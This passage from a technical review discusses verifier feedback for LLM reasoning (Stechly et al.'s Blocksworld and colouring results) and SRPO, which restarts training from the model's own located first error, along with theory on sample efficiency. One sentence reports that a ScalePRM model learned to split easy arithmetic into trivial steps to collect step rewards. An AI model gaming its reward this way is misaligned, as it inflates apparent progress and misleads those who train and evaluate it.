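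With a reliable verifier, the amount of detail in the feedback made almost no difference on three of the tasks. On two of those, fresh attempts worked about as well as feedback and used fewer tokens, because the prompt didn't grow with each attempt. With 25 fresh attempts instead of 15, GPT-4 did better than with any kind of feedback on every task except Blocksworld. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from making enough guesses and having a sound verifier choose among them.

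In Blocksworld, however, describing the first error raised the success rate from 60% to 87%, well above the 68% for fresh attempts. This is probably because each move in a plan depends on where the earlier moves left the blocks, so the first impossible move shows where the plan fails. A colouring has no such order, so its "first" error is just the first clash the program happens to reach, and the colour that needs changing may be somewhere else. Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure as Blocksworld, but GPT-4 may have interpreted it too poorly to use the feedback.

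These findings are mostly compatible with the later ones. In all three sets of experiments, a reliable verdict mattered most. AGPV lost more accuracy without its tools than without any other part, and Thought-ICS made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right until it treated some of its own rejections as unreliable. Stechly and colleagues also did not test resampling from the located step. GPT-4 was told the location but rewrote its whole answer each time, so it could change steps that had been right.

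Stechly and colleagues found that fresh attempts did as well as detailed feedback on most of their tasks. This could also be true of competition mathematics, but neither AGPV nor Thought-ICS includes that comparison. To make it, one would have the solver start over each time the same verifier rejected an answer, until it accepted one, using the same number of tokens.

### Directing credit and blame in training

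Knowing where the error lies may be more useful in training, where the right answers are often known, so the verdict is reliable. GRPO, a common training method used in the ScalePRM experiments, compares each solution's reward with the average for its group. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training discourages every step of a failed solution equally. In the ten-step solution with its first error in step 8, it discourages the seven correct steps as much as steps 8 to 10.

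SRPO, the method in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, uses the location to narrow this down:

1. The model writes a group of solutions from the beginning, as in GRPO.
2. The method takes a failed solution, and the model names its first wrong step.
3. The model writes a second group of solutions that all keep the steps before the error and differ only from that point on.
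4. Each of these solutions receives a reward of 1 or 0 for its final answer, and the method compares it with the others in the second group.
5. For this group, training changes the probability of the new steps only and leaves the shared ones alone.

If the model resumes from step 8 and four of eight new endings are right, the usual scaling gives each right ending +1 and each wrong one −1. Since the endings share their first seven steps, the difference must come from what the model wrote afterwards. If the step named as the first error is too late and all eight endings fail, each ending receives 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. A wrong location therefore wastes computation, but it doesn't directly reward a bad step. Rewards for step labels are riskier in this respect. For example, one of the ScalePRM models learned to split easy arithmetic into trivial steps.

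The paper compares SRPO with RRPO, which works the same way but restarts from a randomly chosen step. In both methods, the solution is known to have failed, so of these comparisons, this one comes closest to directly testing what the error's location adds to a correct verdict. SRPO did better than RRPO and GRPO across benchmarks in mathematics, science, strategy and common sense. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it reached a higher success rate than either and learned 2 to 3 times as fast. Restarts from sound steps produced a right answer nearly twice as often as restarts that kept an error.

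A theoretical result helps explain why the choice of step matters. Call a point in a solution *improvable* if some other next step would raise the expected reward by at least τ, and let *p* be the share of points that are improvable. The paper proves these guarantees for an idealised version of the two methods, where *H* is the number of steps and *R* the maximum reward per step:

| Where to restart | Samples needed, up to a common factor | Guaranteed improvement per update |
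|---|---|---|
| Random points | 1 / (τ²*p*²) | τ²*p*² / (8*HR*) |
| Improvable points only | 1 / τ² | τ²*p* / (16*HR*) |

If one point in ten is improvable, restarting only from those points takes a hundredth of the samples and guarantees five times the improvement, compared with restarting without knowing which points they are. When nearly every point is improvable, knowing where to restart brings little or no advantage.

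The proof assumes a perfect test for improvable points, but SRPO uses the model's own guess about the first error instead. Even a correct guess may not give the best place to restart. If a solution chose an awkward method in step 3 and made its first mistake in step 8, trying a different method might help the model more than correcting the calculation.
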